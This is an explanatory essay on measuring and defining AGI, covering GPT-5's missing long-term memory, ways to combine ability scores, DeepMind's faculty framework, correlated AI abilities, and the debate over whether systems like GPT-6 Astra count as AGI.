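### Why GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories

GPT-5 can remember what a user wrote a few minutes earlier, but the framework counts that as working memory. The storage tests check whether a system retains new experiences, for example by having it recall the gist of a story, repeat a short sequence after a delay, or keep applying a user's correction without a reminder. Khoja and Hiscott explain that a model's weights stay fixed after training, so each new session starts from the same point. They expect storage to be the only one of GPT-5's gaps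 that requires a breakthrough, and think ordinary engineering can probably close the others.

Developers can work around the problem by giving a model a very long context or letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience, and that searching a database does not replace learning from experience.

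Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate a model from the software around it. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that people use notebooks and calculators too. An agent that saves notes in files might therefore get some credit for memory from one grader and none from another, even if it behaved identically for both.

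In MazeBench, an agent noted a rule about sliding on ice and reused it 25,000 actions later, so it had kept something it learned even though its weights had not changed. It seems more useful to test how much such notes let an agent do than to argue about whether they are memory. A person with severe amnesia and a good notebook could keep appointments but would find it hard to get to know a new colleague. Similarly, an agent's notes may preserve a rule but not the many small lessons an employee picks up in a month.

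### How should the scores be combined?

Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores, which amounts to averaging them. A system with 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth gets 90%. An alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. It gives the same system 0% because one of the scores is zero. The table shows both results for a system with nine perfect scores.

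| Score on the tenth ability | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The argument for the geometric mean is that many tasks need several abilities at once. Following a film takes vision, hearing and working memory, and great skill at mathematics can't make up for being unable to see the screen. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which fits the geometric mean better than the sum they use. They also warn that a model that scored 90% in total but couldn't store memories would be severely limited.

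A missing ability only matters for tasks that require it. A deaf person might score 0% on hearing, and therefore have a geometric mean of 0%, but nobody would conclude that they had no general intelligence. The arithmetic mean would lower their score by 10 points, which is still odd but much less so.

The geometric mean also hides progress, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get 0% even though their totals differ by 30 points. It is extremely sensitive near zero. If GPT-5 had earned just 1% of the marks for storing memories, its geometric mean would have been 39% instead of 0%. Graders who award whole points out of ten can't measure a difference that small.

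The better rule depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model to check invoices can ignore how well it processes audio, while someone who wants an AI to replace an employee in a varied job should worry about its weakest ability. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

### Comparing each ability with a range of people

The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 doesn't produce a total. It lists eight basic faculties:

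- perception
- generation, which covers outputs such as speech, text and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

It adds problem solving and social cognition, which each draw on several of the basic faculties. It has no separate entry for mathematics, and it leaves speed to be measured separately because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections.

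Researchers would rank the system on each of ten faculties against a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a secondary education. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median person on any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations, and a system above the median on all ten to do well in many.

Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, about 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. A system could therefore miss this standard and still fall below the median on fewer faculties than most people do.

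The paper's example profiles describe hypothetical systems because Burnell and colleagues did not think existing benchmarks could support profiles of real ones. They found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and noted that many of the good benchmarks are public and therefore open to contamination. Google DeepMind was working with academics on held-out tests to fill these gaps. Until such tests exist for learning, the framework can't compare AI systems with humans on the ability that matters most for adaptability.

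### Do AI abilities rise together?

If a model's abilities all rose together, a model with a high average would rarely have a zero among its scores, and the choice of rule would matter less. People who score well on one mental test do tend to score well on others. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between many tests. They usually find a general factor related to performance on nearly all of them.

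AI models show a similar pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that the capabilities of many AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used to pretrain them. Kearns's dominant factor, which appears to represent model size, fits this result. So does Ho and colleagues' finding that one number per model can predict most benchmark scores.

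A strong common factor lets researchers predict fairly well how a model will rank on one test from its rank on others, but it doesn't show that the abilities depend on each other. Children's height and vocabulary also rise together, because both increase with age, but growing taller doesn't teach a child words. Similarly, larger models have usually trained on more text about every subject, which could raise scores in unrelated subjects at the same time.

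Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories. A test on which all models score zero doesn't correlate with any other test, so it contributes nothing to the analysis. One factor could therefore explain nearly all the differences between models even if none of them could do something that almost every person can.

Abilities that go together in people don't have to go together in models. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for recognising the letters in words, because it processes text in chunks that are often longer than a letter. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for storing new memories. A person must store memories to know that much, so a test of a person's knowledge is also indirect evidence of their memory. GPT-5 got its knowledge from training, which ended before anyone used it, so its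 knowledge is not evidence that it can store new memories in use.

The same test may measure different abilities in people and models. Khoja and Hiscott discuss Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of picture puzzles. In 2025, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher, and better than most people, when they received the puzzles as written descriptions. The picture puzzles mainly test reasoning in people, because almost everyone can see the shapes clearly, but they largely tested vision in those models.

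The common factor is also less useful for comparing the best models with each other. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) contrasts two general indexes from September. Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, put GPT-6 Astra clearly first, with 169 points. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave it 61, the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and below Claude Fable 5.1's 66. Almost any set of tests will rank models of enormously different sizes in the same order, but the ranking of closely matched models depends more on their particular strengths and on which tests are chosen.

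### Has AI already reached human-level intelligence?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, argues that it does. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, take it for granted that people have general intelligence and ask whether AI meets the standards we apply to people. They conclude that "by reasonable standards", some artificial systems are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

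*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to their article, summarises part of their case as the claim that AI can do many of the clever things people do and that the best systems are not confined to one kind of problem. It objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because one person can be generally intelligent without being able to do most of what people in general can do. If AGI means the whole human range, evidence that a system is about as versatile as one person isn't enough to show that it is AGI.

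OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a vaguer claim when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* cites a report in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

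OpenAI's charter defines AGI more concretely, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra does not appear to have met that definition. On the Remote Labor Index, its work was at least as good as a professional's in only 20.8% of freelance projects. Bauschard reads Brockman's remark as a claim that people may later date the start of an era to this model. That may turn out to be right, but no current test could disprove it.

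Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize does not claim that the system is an AGI, because it never regarded a top score as proof. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports that Lukas Donkers, a developer of the benchmark's games, said beforehand that a system could master the benchmark without being an AGI, but that while it remained unsolved people could be very confident that AGI had not arrived. On this view, Astra's score removed one reason to think that AGI had not arrived, but was not enough to show that it had.

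Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet described progress as twice as fast as he had expected and now expects AGI sooner. This is compatible with ARC Prize's caution, since a result can show that AGI is closer without showing that anyone has reached it.

Todd compared the AI of spring 2026 with four prominent definitions and concluded that it met none. Todd also listed several things it still did worse than almost all people, including managing a project for more than a couple of days, getting around visually, dealing with someone trying to cheat it, and learning from experience over longer periods. Some of these gaps have since narrowed. For example, the translation of the Bun project took 11 days, although an engineer supervised it.

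*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses six approaches to defining AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025.

| Approach to defining AGI | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of performance and generality | No |
| Profile of human mental abilities | No |
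| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers |
| AGI has no fixed meaning | No verdict |

One person did all the scoring, so others might fill in the table differently. Newer results could also change some of the answers. For example, the discussion of learning efficiency cites the 24% score that won the 2025 ARC competition, but the winner a year later scored above 90%. The disagreement in the table doesn't come from missing data, though, since all six approaches used the same evidence.

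### Are human minds general?

Goldfeder and colleagues think human intelligence is the wrong standard of generality because it is specialised. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, yet it is not especially hard to write a program that beats him. In their view, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and people in general are bad at it. Evolution made humans good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and understanding what they see. On this account, humans feel general because they don't notice the problems they can't solve.

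Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

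The reply is correct, but the human range is still a useful yardstick. Most possible problems, such as learning a list of a trillion random digits, interest no one. The tasks people can do include nearly all the work that employers now pay for, so it is worth knowing how many of them an AI system can do, whether or not "general" is the right word.

Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal also relies partly on comparison with humans. They want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any important human task and could also cover tasks that people can't do. Testing for the first ability would still require a list of important human tasks and a human baseline for each.

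Their argument works better as a warning against treating human ability as the maximum. *A Definition of AGI* already gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, so a later model would score no higher on that ability even if it proved the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't raise the score either. A model could be far from human breadth and still do things that no human has done.

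### Do critics keep moving the goalposts?

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a judge could tell a machine from a person in a written conversation. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed such a test in 2025 and that this barely made the news. The article cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real" intelligence whenever a machine meets the old definition, so that they can keep thinking of themselves as special.

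The other explanation, for which there is good evidence, is that conversation turned out to be a poor proxy for the rest of human ability. In May 2025, o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while people solved about half or more of them on average. GPT-5, released that August, could not store memories. A judge in a text chat would probably not have noticed either weakness. Turing's test was a reasonable choice when no machine could hold a conversation, because everyone who could hold one also had the other abilities.

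Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the accusation more specific by saying that critics are pushing the definition of AGI out towards superintelligence. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, published its own criteria for AGI in August 2025. They require software that pursues goals in different fields by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building tools. Forrester deserves credit for publishing them before the models it now judges existed. But as worded, the criteria don't set a level of skill, which makes it easier for a "barely competent" system to pass.

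Forrester's targets include Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry who helped write *A Definition of AGI*. Forrester says Marcus then shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet, several of which would require something closer to superintelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) did respond to Astra by asking whether it could make progress on those tasks. But he made the bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, well before the definition appeared, so he did not invent a harder test after AI had passed an easier one. It is fair to ask why he uses two standards of such different difficulty, and which of them he means by AGI.

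Replacing a test is reasonable if systems that pass it still fail at things ordinary people can do and the new test stays within ordinary people's abilities. ARC-AGI-3 roughly met these conditions at launch. The best models scored below 1%, while members of the public finished 42% of their attempts at the published games.

Some proposed tests of human-level ability are too hard for most people. Bauschard describes a thought experiment by Hassabis in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1910 must come up with general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. This would be a very good test of invention, but almost every human would fail it, so failing it can't show that a system is below human level. ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test invention, will face the same objection unless ordinary people can do its tasks.

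The standard can also become looser. Scientific American reports that an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. According to the report that Siegler cites, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era about ten months later and said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.
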